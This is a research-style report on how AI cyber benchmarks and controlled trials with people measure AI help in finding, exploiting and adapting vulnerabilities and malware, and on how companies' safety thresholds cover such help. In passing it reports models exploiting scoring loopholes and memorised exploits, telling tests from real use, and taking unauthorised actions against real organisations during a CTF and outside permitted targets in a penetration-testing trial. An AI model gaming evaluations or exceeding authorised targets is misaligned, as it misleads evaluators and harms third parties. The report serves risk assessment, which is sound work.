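Competition organisers plant the flaws in most CTF challenges, often in small programs. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) instead uses 1,507 real vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects. The vulnerabilities were found by OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds huge numbers of random inputs into programs and records which inputs make them fail.

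In the main version of CyberGym, the model gets a program's unpatched source code and a written description of a flaw in it, and must produce an input that triggers the flaw. An automatic check then runs the input on the unpatched and patched versions of the program. The input succeeds if it crashes the unpatched version but not the patched one. Wang and colleagues call a successful input a proof of concept. Such an input is more limited than some published exploit code, because crashing a program doesn't give an attacker control of it.

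The researchers vary the task's difficulty by changing what they give the model. At level 0, it gets the code without a description. Level 1 is the main version, level 2 adds a record of where the program crashed, and level 3 adds the patch and the repaired code. Level 3 is close to what Google found exploit_agent doing when it worked out flaws from their patches. Wang and colleagues have a working input for every flaw but don't supply it at any level, so the model never has an existing attack to modify.

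GPT-5 with extended reasoning had the best score in the original CyberGym study, 22%. For comparison, Wang and colleagues cite a survey in which human experts needed about five hours to reproduce a known vulnerability from public reports. Anthropic had dropped CyberGym as saturated by September 2026, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1.

*On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) reports that the scoring can credit a model with reproducing the described flaw when it has triggered a different one, because that input can also crash the old version and not the new one. The other flaw is real and might suit an attacker just as well, but finding it is a different skill from reproducing a reported flaw.

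*CyberGym-E2E* (2026) covers more of the process. In its 920 tasks, a model has to find a flaw, trigger it and write a patch. The tests also check that the patched software still works, though it is hard to write enough checks to cover everything a program does.

*CVE-Bench* (2025) is much smaller, with 40 known vulnerabilities in web applications, all with severity scores of at least 9 out of 10. The model attacks a working copy of the application in an isolated environment. Testers can tell the model about the flaw or leave it to find one itself. To succeed, the model has to cause a specified kind of harm, such as running its own code on the server.

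In March 2025, the best published results on CVE-Bench were 10% without a description of the flaw and 12.5% with one, a difference of one task out of 40. *CyberEvolver* (2026) lists a 90% score for GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. That score comes from the original version of the benchmark. Later auditing found design problems in that version, which newer versions try to fix. OpenAI had retired CVE-Bench too by September.

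### Turning a flaw into a working exploit

As models came close to the maximum score on the older tests, researchers began testing what an attacker has to do after finding a flaw. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gives the model an input that triggers a known vulnerability, along with a description, the source code and a copy of the target to attack. The model has to develop the input into an exploit that runs code without permission, and retrieve a flag to prove that the exploit works.

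CERT/CC's older rating scale described this step, from proof-of-concept code to working code. Of the large benchmarks, ExploitGym is probably the closest to testing adaptation, because the model starts with part of an attack, though it still has to write most of the exploit.

An AI judge also reads the record of each attempt and rejects the attempt if the model used an easier flaw or reproduced a known public exploit. That rule makes sense for measuring exploitation skill. But adjusting a public exploit to a new target is a way of adapting existing code, and the judge might well reject that too.

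ExploitGym originally had 898 tasks involving ordinary programs, the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) and V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. With standard defences off and a two-hour limit, Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks (17%) and GPT-5.5 solved 120 (13%). GPT-5.5 did better on the Linux kernel, solving 22 tasks to Mythos Preview's 12. Turning the defences on lowered success rates substantially, but the models still produced some working exploits.

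By September, GPT-6 Astra was solving 42.4% of a revised set of 869 tasks, compared with 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI limited how much text the models could produce rather than how much time they had, so some of the rise since May may come from that change.

OpenAI and Anthropic reported several other tests in their September system cards. The table shows the results, and some of the percentages for OpenAI's models come from noze.

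| Test | What the model gets | What counts as success | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 41 known flaws in V8, with their patches | Up to 16 steps towards running any code the attacker wants | GPT-6 Astra: 100%. Claude Mythos 5.1: complete exploits in 222 of 410 runs |
| OpenAI's newer version of ExploitBench | Flaws disclosed from June to August 2026 | Exploits for the newer flaws | GPT-6 Astra: 39.0%. GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.5% |
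| Firefox 147 | 50 groups of crashes in the browser's JavaScript engine | Reading a secret and copying it elsewhere | Claude Mythos 5.1: 245 of 250 attempts |
| OSS-Fuzz (Anthropic's test) | About 830 places to start looking in fully patched software, with no hints | Five grades, from a crash to taking control of the program | Claude Mythos 5.1: some success in 78.7% of trials, top grade on 17 targets |
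| SRE-Bench | 262 finished programs without source code | Meeting all six objectives of a reverse-engineering task | GPT-6 Astra: 88.0% on the first try, 99.2% within four |
| SEC-bench Pro | Two JavaScript engines with 183 confirmed flaws | An input that triggers the intended flaw | GPT-6 Astra: 85.4% |
| Sandbox Bench | Source code for 22 targets, nearly all with undisclosed flaws | Retrieving a flag | GPT-6 Astra: 10 of 22. GPT-5.6 Sol: 1 of 22 |

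Different scoring methods exaggerate the gap between the two ExploitBench results. OpenAI gives a model full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts produces a complete exploit, while Anthropic counts every run separately. A model with a 20% chance of success on each independent attempt would succeed at least once in five tries 67% of the time. In some of Anthropic's runs, the model also received encouragement to continue after it stopped early.

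OpenAI thinks Astra's 100% score may be inflated, because the model may have seen material about these older flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different known vulnerability and exploited that instead. Its much lower score on recent flaws fits this explanation, though the newer flaws may also be harder and the scoring may differ.

Memorized exploits make it harder to measure whether a model can write new ones. But a model that has memorized a lot of public attack code could be very helpful to someone who wants to adapt that code. A test that removes every familiar vulnerability measures the ability to write new exploits more cleanly, but it leaves out this kind of help.

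The OSS-Fuzz results show that exploiting a flaw is much harder than finding one. Mythos 5.1 found flaws about as well as two earlier Claude models did. It reached the top grade on more targets than either, but still on only about 2% of them.

Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that Mythos 5.2, released in November, is better still at finding vulnerabilities.

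### One exploit moved to a harder target

The clearest example of adaptation in either system card comes from an OpenAI experiment with an unnamed browser. OpenAI's experts asked GPT-6 Astra to find undisclosed flaws in the browser and exploit them. They supervised for safety and checked the results but gave the model no ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working exploit, but the experts realised that the copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt the exploit to the public release, which took another 12 hours.

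The second stage counts as adaptation, but the fact that it took 12 hours rather than 29 does not show that adaptation is easier. The 29 hours included finding the flaws, and by the second stage the model had already analysed the browser and written the exploit it was adapting. An attacker adapting someone else's code would not have that advantage. OpenAI also gave Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents, which many attackers could not afford to run for so long.

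### The UK AI Security Institute's network exercises

Real attackers usually have to get through several systems before they reach anything valuable. Testers can measure how well a model does this on a cyber range, which is a practice network. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* uses two ranges. In "The Last Ones", a model has to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, and in "Cooling Tower", a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The score is the number of steps completed, and a model solves the range if it finishes the last step.

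AISI tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each tenfold increase in the computing power a model could use during the attack improved performance by roughly the same amount, and AISI saw no sign of this levelling off.

In later testing, UK AISI found that a newer version of Mythos Preview solved "The Last Ones", the corporate network, in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower", which no model had solved before, in three of ten. GPT-5.5 solved "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts, up from two of ten in an earlier test.

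If every attempt has the same chance of success, three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. A change from two successes to three is therefore little evidence of improvement. However, solving "Cooling Tower" even once shows that the model can do it.

The exercises measure planning and persistence better than CTF puzzles do, because a mistake at one step can block all the later ones. They are easier than attacks on well-protected companies because they lack some of the defences of real networks. As with Cybench, completing a step doesn't show whether the model ran a public tool, altered one or wrote its own.

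OpenAI's system card includes similar tests by Irregular, a company that assesses AI models' hacking abilities. GPT-6 Astra solved nine of the company's ten long scenarios at least once, with an average success rate of 59%. GPT-5.6 Sol solved six, with an average of 27%.

### Which features of adaptation do the tests include?

The next table marks which of six features of adaptation in real attacks each test includes. A dash means the published descriptions don't support a mark. A test counts as requiring the model to preserve function if the model has to change a program without breaking it, whether the program is an exploit or ordinary software. The table also includes a test by Luca Compagna of the security company Endor Labs, in which models repair vulnerable code.

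| Test | Existing attack code supplied | Unfamiliar code to understand | Changed target | Original function to preserve | Realistic defence | Human user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | – | In some tasks | – | – | – | – |
| CyberGym | – | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| CyberGym-E2E | – | Yes | – | Yes, when patching | – | – |
| CVE-Bench | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| ExploitGym | A triggering input | Yes | – | – | Optional | – |
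| ExploitBench | – | Yes | – | – | Some | – |
| Firefox 147 | Triggering inputs | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| SRE-Bench | – | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Endor Labs' repair test | – | Yes | – | Yes | – | – |
| AISI's network exercises | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| OpenAI's browser experiment | The model's own exploit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |

Most of the tests require the model to understand unfamiliar code, which is a large part of adapting someone else's program. Only OpenAI's browser experiment changes the target, and it covers a single exploit. None of the tests involves a human user, so they can't measure uplift.

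The Firefox test includes choosing what to work from, a part of adaptation that is easy to overlook. The model gets 50 groups of crashes and has to work out which could lead to a usable exploit. Attackers had a similar choice among the mostly broken exploits for the PHP flaws. In Anthropic's test, though, every crash is real, so the model doesn't have to rule out fakes.

Repair tests show how a safe evaluation could check that a changed program still works. Compagna (2026) asked Claude Fable 5 to fix 200 vulnerabilities in real software. It passed the functional tests in 59.8% of tasks but the security tests in only 19.0%, so its changes often left the software working but not secure. An attacker adapting malware has the same kind of problem, because the new version has to do something different while keeping what made the old one useful.

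### Are CTFs a good proxy for adaptation?

Zhang and colleagues argue that carefully chosen CTF challenges can be effective proxies for real hacking. Adapting an exploit takes some of the same skills, since the attacker has to read unfamiliar code, work out why the exploit fails on the new target, and keep trying changes until it works. A model that can't solve simple CTF tasks would probably struggle with much of that. In 2024, the best models failed every Cybench task that took the fastest team more than 11 minutes, which was a good reason to doubt that they could do difficult adaptations alone.

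CTFs also have clear scoring, unlike the tests of whether modified malware still works. The time humans take to solve them gives a rough measure of difficulty, which most of the malware experiments lack.

CTFs are also usually safe to run, but only if the model stays inside the exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a CTF challenge that AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without its cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests.

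Keeping models offline makes the tests safer but less like adapting existing code. Attackers who adapt code usually start by looking for it online, as the operator of the React2Shell campaign did. An offline model can use only what it learned in training and what the testers supply. Testers could compensate by including a selection of harmless code to modify, but most of the benchmarks don't include one.

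One argument against relying on CTFs is that they are designed to be solvable. Zhang and colleagues checked that every Cybench task had a solution, and they acknowledge that each challenge typically tests one skill in isolation. A real attacker doesn't know in advance that a solution exists. In the failed attack on an NGINX server, for example, neither the AI assistant nor its operator could be sure that the downloaded exploit would work. Knowing when to give up on borrowed code is a useful skill, and solvable puzzles don't test it.

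Models with similarly high CTF scores can also differ greatly in ability. Given enough tries, Claude Opus 4.6 solved nearly all of Cybench, which made it look almost equal to Mythos Preview. But Mythos Preview solved 157 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and Opus 4.6 solved only 15.

AI models may improve quickly at some skills while hardly improving at others that matter for adapting malicious code. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports separate scores for different skills on short tasks. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, average success rose from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but only from 51% to 52% in evading detection. Most of the malware-modification experiments aimed to evade detection, and attackers commonly change their code for the same reason. A single score for "cyber capability" would have hidden how little evasion improved.

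For these reasons, CTFs are better for ruling out a capability in weak models than for measuring how much strong ones help with adaptation. Tests like ExploitGym measure this better, but they cover only exploits, not the other malware that attackers adapt. None of the tests in the table includes anything like moving ransomware from Windows to VMware ESXi, which mostly involves ordinary programming for an unfamiliar system and gave even the Conti gang trouble.

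### Why scores can overstate or understate the risk

The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review by a large group of experts chaired by computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warns of an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's results in pre-release tests don't reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be in practice. It also warns that more models can now distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests.

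Scores can be too high because the model remembers the answer or finds a shortcut that the scoring doesn't catch. Both have happened in the tests above. OpenAI found that the public scoring program for SEC-bench Pro could not accurately detect whether a model had triggered the intended flaw, and had another AI agent check the results. ExploitGym's tasks have since been taken offline, partly to prevent shortcuts.

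A test that leaves out defences can also overstate the risk. The Firefox test omits the browser's process sandbox, a barrier that limits the damage an exploit can do, so Mythos 5.1's 245 successes in 250 attempts don't mean it could take over a normal copy of Firefox 98% of the time. Irregular found no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra on fully hardened targets, even though Astra found and exploited serious flaws in widely used software.

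Many attackers look for unpatched systems rather than well-defended ones. A model that fails against the best defences could still help these attackers, so a test against fully protected systems could understate the risk.

Tests also understate what a model can do if they stop it too early. In ExploitGym, which had a 120-minute limit, Mythos Preview's successful attempts took 55 minutes on average, but its average over all tasks was 102 minutes, so many attempts must have reached or nearly reached the limit. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded seven times and the older Opus 4.6 succeeded 15 times, but Opus 4.7 spent an average of only 14 minutes on each task, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7's low score may partly reflect giving up or refusing early rather than a lack of skill.

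Anthropic tested how persistence affects Mythos 5.1's score on ExploitBench. In half of the runs, the testing software prompted the model to keep going whenever it stopped before finishing. The average score rose from 11.80 to 12.61 steps out of 16. An attacker can also prompt the model to continue by typing a short message.

Additional computing can affect test results even more. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that if AISI removed its cap on how much text a model could process, the model would succeed too often for AISI to estimate reliably how long a task it could handle. AISI's researchers cautioned against treating any single benchmark result as a precise measure of capability.

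These errors could affect adaptation and creation differently. Memorised solutions inflate scores on tests meant to require new exploits, so they can make a model look better at creation than it is. The same tests can understate how useful a model is for adaptation, because withholding existing code, keeping the model offline and rejecting public exploits remove help that a person adapting code would normally have. Nobody has measured the size of either effect.

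## What have controlled trials with people found?

Trials with people are the most direct way to measure uplift. In hacking trials, the chatbots of 2024 and 2025 mostly gave small or uncertain benefits. A trial published in November 2026 found a large benefit for people working with an AI agent. The main results of these trials don't separate adapting malicious code from writing it new. There is more research on new and existing code in ordinary programming, but it is only loosely comparable to work on malware.

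### Meta's volunteers in 2024

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) tested whether Meta's Llama 3 405B model helped people break into computers. The 62 volunteers were Meta employees, half of them experts in offensive security and half with other technical backgrounds. Each volunteer spent an hour attacking a practice machine using a search engine, then an hour attacking a different one using both a search engine and the model. The researchers divided each attack into four phases, from finding out what the target was running to taking full control of it.

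The 31 novices completed 39 phases with the model and 32 without it, out of a possible 124 each time. The experts completed 6% fewer phases with the model. Neither difference was statistically significant, meaning differences this large could easily arise by chance if the model had no effect. No novice took full control of either machine.

Everyone used the model in the second hour, so practice from the first hour could have made it look more helpful than it was. Other features of the trial could have hidden a benefit. Some sessions ran late, which may have put people under time pressure, and one volunteer waited for the model to finish its long answers because observers wanted the complete text. Both machines were among the easiest the hosting service offers, and nobody received code to adapt.

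Of the novices, 71% felt that they learned faster or more efficiently with the model, but volunteers' answers hardly correlated with how much time they saved.

### RAND's trial for the UK AI Security Institute

AISI commissioned a larger trial from RAND, a non-profit research organisation, to find out how much AI helps less skilled attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Half of the 157 participants had access to AI models, including Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 from Anthropic, o3 and GPT-5 from OpenAI, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google.

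Participants attempted three attack chains, each a series of questions that led through a complete attack. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with more technical experience. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI.

Among people who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI, saving about 55% of the time, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast, saving about 29%. If AI helped slower people finish, these ratios understate the time saved, because they cover only those who finished.

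Most estimates for completing a chain were not statistically significant, and neither were the speed ratios. The trial therefore doesn't establish that AI helped novices more than technical participants, although Aguirre and colleagues point out that studies in other fields have found that AI narrows skill gaps.

The challenges covered network operations, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Adapting supplied code was not one of these areas. Participants may have altered public exploits, but a completion rate can't show whether they did.

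### Why the RAND result doesn't show zero uplift

A result that isn't statistically significant can be compatible with both no uplift and a large uplift. In an invented example, 24 of 50 novices with AI finish the attack chain, compared with 15 of 50 without it, a gain of 18 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval would run from about -1 to 37 points, so the true effect could be zero or twice the observed gain. If the true effect were 18 points, AI would add 180 completed attacks for every thousand novices who tried.

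Almost everyone in both groups failed to complete the two harder chains, so completion rates could hardly have shown any uplift, even if AI got people much further before they failed. Aguirre and colleagues found that novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. They call this "onboarding" uplift and suggest that AI gave people some mix of basic skills and the motivation to continue.

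If AI mostly helps people get started, it might add less for attackers who already have working code, because a leaked builder or a public exploit also gives a beginner a start. But beginners often can't understand someone else's code, and chatbots are good at explaining it. The RAND results are compatible with both possibilities.

The models' safeguards also hindered participants. Half of those with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of that half, about a fifth of everyone with AI, needed three or more follow-ups. The result is a fair measure of uplift from the products as offered, but it probably understates what the same models could have added without the refusals.

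### A smaller trial of AI-written code

A smaller trial with models of the same generation, *Script Kiddie Uplift* by Che, Poveda and colleagues, found a somewhat clearer benefit. "Script kiddie" is a dismissive name for an attacker with little skill who relies on other people's programs. In the trial, 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight tasks. Some had code written by a language model, and the others had only the internet.

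People with the code got 0.88 steps further on average (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71), and they completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks. But a second analysis, which treated each task as a separate small study, found no statistically significant difference. It estimated a 59% chance that a randomly chosen person with the code would do better than one without it, where 50% would mean no difference. The interval ran from 46% to 72%, a range Che and colleagues attribute to having only eight tasks.

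The weaker performers seemed to gain the most. Among people who completed tasks in both settings, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of the gap to the top performers. Some of this narrowing might have happened without AI, because people who do unusually badly on one task tend to do better on the next.

This trial comes closer than the RAND trial to testing help with writing new code, because participants received newly written code. They may have had to change that code to make it work, but that would still differ from adapting existing malware. The internet-only group is a sensible baseline because it could search for public code.

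### Why the RAND result may already be out of date

A second RAND study, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, June 2026), tested Claude Code on the same challenges. Claude Code is an agent that can run commands and write programs on the user's computer. With Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, it solved every challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The people in the original trial had used chatbots, and almost none of them solved the harder challenges, for which they had up to eight hours.

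The researchers' instructions to the agent contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and they intervened only when a process stopped responding. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve the challenges. That is plausible, but the researchers ran the agent themselves and did not observe novices using it. In at least one case, a model also saved time by building on what a different model had already done to the target, so the recorded times may slightly understate how long the models would need on their own.

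Even so, those details can't fully explain such a large gap. A novice would almost certainly fail the harder challenges without AI, but would probably succeed by handing the whole task to an agent. The uplift could therefore be close to the maximum on tasks where the first trial could detect almost none.

Sperisen and colleagues also point out that unskilled attackers used to need malicious code from more skilled programmers even to exploit a known vulnerability, and that an agent can now write and run such code on demand. These attackers may therefore go from reusing code unchanged to having AI write it new, without ever adapting it. The agent would help them most where nobody has published a usable exploit, and may add little except convenience where a finished tool is already available.

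Models have continued to improve since then. In December 2026, Kovacs reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest practice network AISI had built. The network simulates the systems of a company that produces sensitive commercial research, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

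Agents may do so much better partly because many people are bad at using chatbots for this work. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) followed 41 people who used an AI assistant in a 24-hour capture-the-flag contest. The researchers read 2,299 messages and found that poor prompts and missing context often held people back more than the model's reasoning did. They also ran 12 combinations of agent and model on the same 17 new challenges. The best combination cost about $96 and scored 4,900 of the 7,700 available points, which would have earned second place in the contest.

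Everyone in that study had AI, so it can't measure uplift. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) compares one novice, who worked with an AI agent for almost a year, with 29 earlier competitors, but practice over that time could explain much of any improvement. Neither study had participants adapt an existing attack.

### Skilled testers with an agent

In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a trial with 40 people who had penetration testing experience. They paired participants mainly by experience and randomly gave one member of each pair access to an AI tool, Claude Code running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. They chose this model partly because it seldom refused authorised work. Everyone had eight hours to attack identical copies of a company-style network and could pursue whatever they found.

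Two experts rated each security problem by its severity, from 1 point for minor information to 8 for complete control of a system. A third expert helped settle disagreements. This scoring gives credit for partial success.

| | Without AI | With AI | Agent alone (one run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Average number of findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Reached the internal network | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | No |
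| Acted outside the permitted targets | 2 of 20 | 15 of 20 | Yes |

The person with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs. If AI made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about four times in 10,000. AI raised the rate of reaching the internal network by 50 percentage points, compared with the 18 points that novices gained on RAND's easiest chain.

Individual skill still mattered a lot. The highest score, 158, came from someone without AI, and the best score with AI was 135. The group without AI also made 16 findings that nobody with AI made, 11 of them in the top two grades of severity. Pogorelec (2026), in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, reports a similar pattern from Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking exercises. Teams with AI were faster, but the top human team solved more challenges.

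Yu and colleagues think that people and AI together can get further than either can alone. The comparison between people with and without AI supports the claim that people get further with AI than without it. The claim that they also get further than AI alone depends on a single run of the agent, which scored well but never reached the internal network. An agent that could get in 65% of the time, as the people with AI did, would still fail about one run in three.

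The control group may also have been at an unusual disadvantage. In a separate survey by Yu and colleagues, 95% of 167 people with penetration-testing experience had used AI tools for the work in the past year. If the trial's participants were similar, most of the control group had to work without a tool they were used to. They might then have done worse than equally skilled people who had never relied on AI, which would make the uplift look larger.

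Criminals could also gain more than these testers did. Participants with AI stepped in 1,131 times while the agent worked, about a fifth of the time to restrict or stop it. Many of the restrictions kept the agent within the permitted targets. Criminals have no such limits, though an agent that moves freely across a network may attract attention.

### What the trials tested

The next table compares the four trials that measured people's results both with and without AI.

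| Trial | People | Help from AI | Main result | Did people adapt supplied code? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | 62 Meta employees | Llama 3 405B as a chatbot | No significant difference | No |
| Aguirre and colleagues | 157 novices and technical participants | Chatbots from 2025 | 18 and 5 points on the easiest chain, mostly not significant | Not as a task of its own |
| Che and colleagues | 38 novices | Code written by mid-2025 models | 0.88 of a step further | Unclear, and any supplied code came from a model |
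| Yu and colleagues | 40 experienced testers | Claude Code with a DeepSeek model | Score 2.5 times as high | Not as a task of its own |

The results show no clear trend, because the trials differ in their participants, tasks and scoring as well as in the AI. Two changes probably explain much of the difference between the results of the RAND trial and the one by Yu and colleagues. The later trial used an agent, which can carry out its own suggestions, while a chatbot's user has to copy them across and work out what went wrong. It also recorded partial progress, so it was less likely to miss a benefit.

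Other researchers have studied how people understand a program that someone else wrote, which is only the first step in adapting malware. *Humans vs. Machines* (2026) describes a study in which Basque and colleagues had 48 people work out what finished programs did, with and without help from a language model, and scored them on how much they understood per unit of time. According to Yu and colleagues, the benefit varied with people's expertise, and unreliable answers could cancel it out.

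### New and existing code in ordinary programming

Researchers have run larger and more frequent trials of programming than of hacking because software companies care a lot about whether AI speeds up programmers. Peng and colleagues ran an early trial of GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. They asked developers to write a new program, some with Copilot and some without. Those with Copilot took significantly less time, according to *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024).

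METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found the opposite when developers worked on their own established projects. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), it had 16 experienced developers complete 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of the time, and even afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%.

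AI helped with new code in one trial and hindered work on existing code in the other. The trials also differed in the tools, the tasks and how well the developers knew the code. *AI-driven Software Development* (2026) adds that METR's developers lost time reviewing and correcting the AI's suggestions, which takes longer where standards are high. Any of these differences could account for the contrast. If it does come from whether the code was new, and the same is true of malware, AI would help more with creation than with adaptation.

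METR's follow-up trial (2026) makes the simple version of the argument harder to defend. It began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers now took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took an estimated 4% less (15% less to 9% more).

Some of the new developers' projects were smaller, newer and less mature. If AI mainly helped with new code, we might expect these developers to have gained more than the original ones, but their estimated gain was smaller. This is only weak evidence against the idea, because the intervals overlap heavily and the two groups differed in other ways. These results also go out of date quickly. The best estimate for the original developers changed from a slowdown to a speed-up in less than a year, although they were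 still working on existing code.

METR has little confidence in its new estimates. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. The trial therefore missed many tasks on which AI would have saved the most time, and METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger. Researchers who study hacking may soon face the same problem if skilled people refuse to join a group that has to work without AI.

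Other methods give larger estimates but depend on more assumptions. In a survey published in May 2026, people estimated a median threefold gain in speed from AI (METR, 2026). METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of how much AI had added to the value of their work, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in the 2025 trial had been. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued from the amount of code Anthropic's staff produce that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, though some colleagues disagree. These figures cover programming as a whole, so they can't be used to compare writing new code with adapting existing code.

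### How far the comparison with malware holds

The developers in METR's 2025 trial knew their projects extremely well, which left less for an AI to contribute. Some attackers also know their code well. The LockBit developers had maintained their own ransomware for years, and the Russian-linked group that Anthropic observed was rebuilding its own malware. But someone who downloads Babuk's leaked source code is new to it, and may get much more out of a model that can explain the code.

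Malware is also usually smaller than a mature software project, and a current model can read an average-length program from the MASCOT collection in one go. In a large project, a change in one place can break distant code that neither the model nor the programmer had checked. This happens less in small programs, so AI should have less trouble with them.

Attackers also don't have to satisfy an open-source maintainer, who may require tests, documentation and adherence to the project's style before accepting a change. The operator behind the React2Shell thefts appears to have stolen data from dozens of targets despite using badly flawed tools. If reviewing and correcting the AI's suggestions caused much of the slowdown that METR measured, attackers could avoid much of it by accepting worse code.

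How much failure attackers can accept depends on the attack. Someone who scans thousands of unpatched machines can profit even if the code fails on most of them. A ransomware gang has more to lose from a mistake, because victims have little reason to pay if the program has damaged their files beyond recovery. Attackers with only one chance at a well-guarded target may need to test their code as carefully as a software company does.

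These differences suggest that AI may help more with adapting malware than METR's 2025 result implies. Caution is still needed because malware, unlike ordinary programs, has to work while defenders try to find and remove it, and the machines in RAND's trial weren't actively defended. Sperisen and colleagues argue that future tests should include defenders who can detect and counter an attack, although this would make the tests much more complex and expensive.

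Defenders can use AI as well. Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, studied 58 people who tried to recognise phishing emails or intrusions. With a language model's help, they raised fewer false alarms about emails and missed fewer intrusions. A trial that gives AI only to attackers may therefore overstate how many more attacks would succeed.

Security products may also hinder adaptation more than creation. They recognise many well-known malicious programs, so someone who reuses old code often has to disguise it as well as make it do something new. A newly written program doesn't have this problem at first, though products that monitor how software behaves may still catch it.

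## Which tasks do company safety thresholds and risk models count?

Most AI companies' cyber thresholds are about finding new vulnerabilities or automating whole attacks, often against well-defended targets. None of the thresholds compared below mentions adapting existing malicious code, though a few are broad enough to include it. Some researchers instead estimate which steps of an attack AI makes cheaper or more likely to succeed. Their methods can account for adaptation, but their published results don't separate it from other kinds of help.

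A threshold is a level of capability or risk at which a company says it will test a model further, add safeguards or hold back a release. Companies publish their thresholds in documents usually called frontier safety frameworks. If a threshold leaves out some kind of harm, the company may still act on that harm under other policies, but the threshold doesn't commit it to.

### What the thresholds cover

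The table covers six developers. Anthropic's row comes from the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July. The other five come from *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), in which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compares its members' thresholds as of January 2026. The last column is an interpretation of the wording.

| Threshold | New vulnerabilities | Whole attacks | Less skilled people | Scale | Would adaptation count? |
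|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Any "operationally relevant" ones | Yes, on reasonably hardened targets | – | Yes | Yes, if it removed a bottleneck to scaling attacks |
| OpenAI, Critical | Yes, in many hardened systems | Yes, using novel strategies | – | – | Only as part of a new attack |
| Google DeepMind, Cyber uplift level 1 | – | – | – | Yes, as severe expected harm | Possibly, if the added harm were large enough |
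| Amazon | Yes | – | Moderately skilled people | – | No |
| Meta, Cyber 1 to 3 | Cyber 2 | Cyber 1 | – | Cyber 3, for fraud and scams | Only within a fully automated attack on a well-protected company |
| Microsoft, High and Critical | As an example | – | Yes | – | Probably |
| Anthropic | No cyber threshold | – | – | – | – |

Of the company thresholds, Amazon's most clearly excludes adaptation. It requires "material uplift" that would enable a moderately skilled person to discover new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation. Helping thousands of people turn public proofs of concept into working attacks would not meet it. The threshold does name a baseline for uplift, which is other publicly available research or tools.

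Microsoft's wording leaves the most room to count adaptation of existing code. A model is Critical if it gives a low-skilled person meaningful uplift in identifying and exploiting "major vulnerabilities", which don't have to be new. A model that helped such a person make a public exploit work against unpatched servers might well qualify.

OpenAI's High threshold covers models that remove bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. If a lack of programming skill keeps people from extending a public proof of concept, as it may have for the React2Shell operator, a model that supplies the skill removes a bottleneck. OpenAI's examples, however, are automating whole attacks and automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities.

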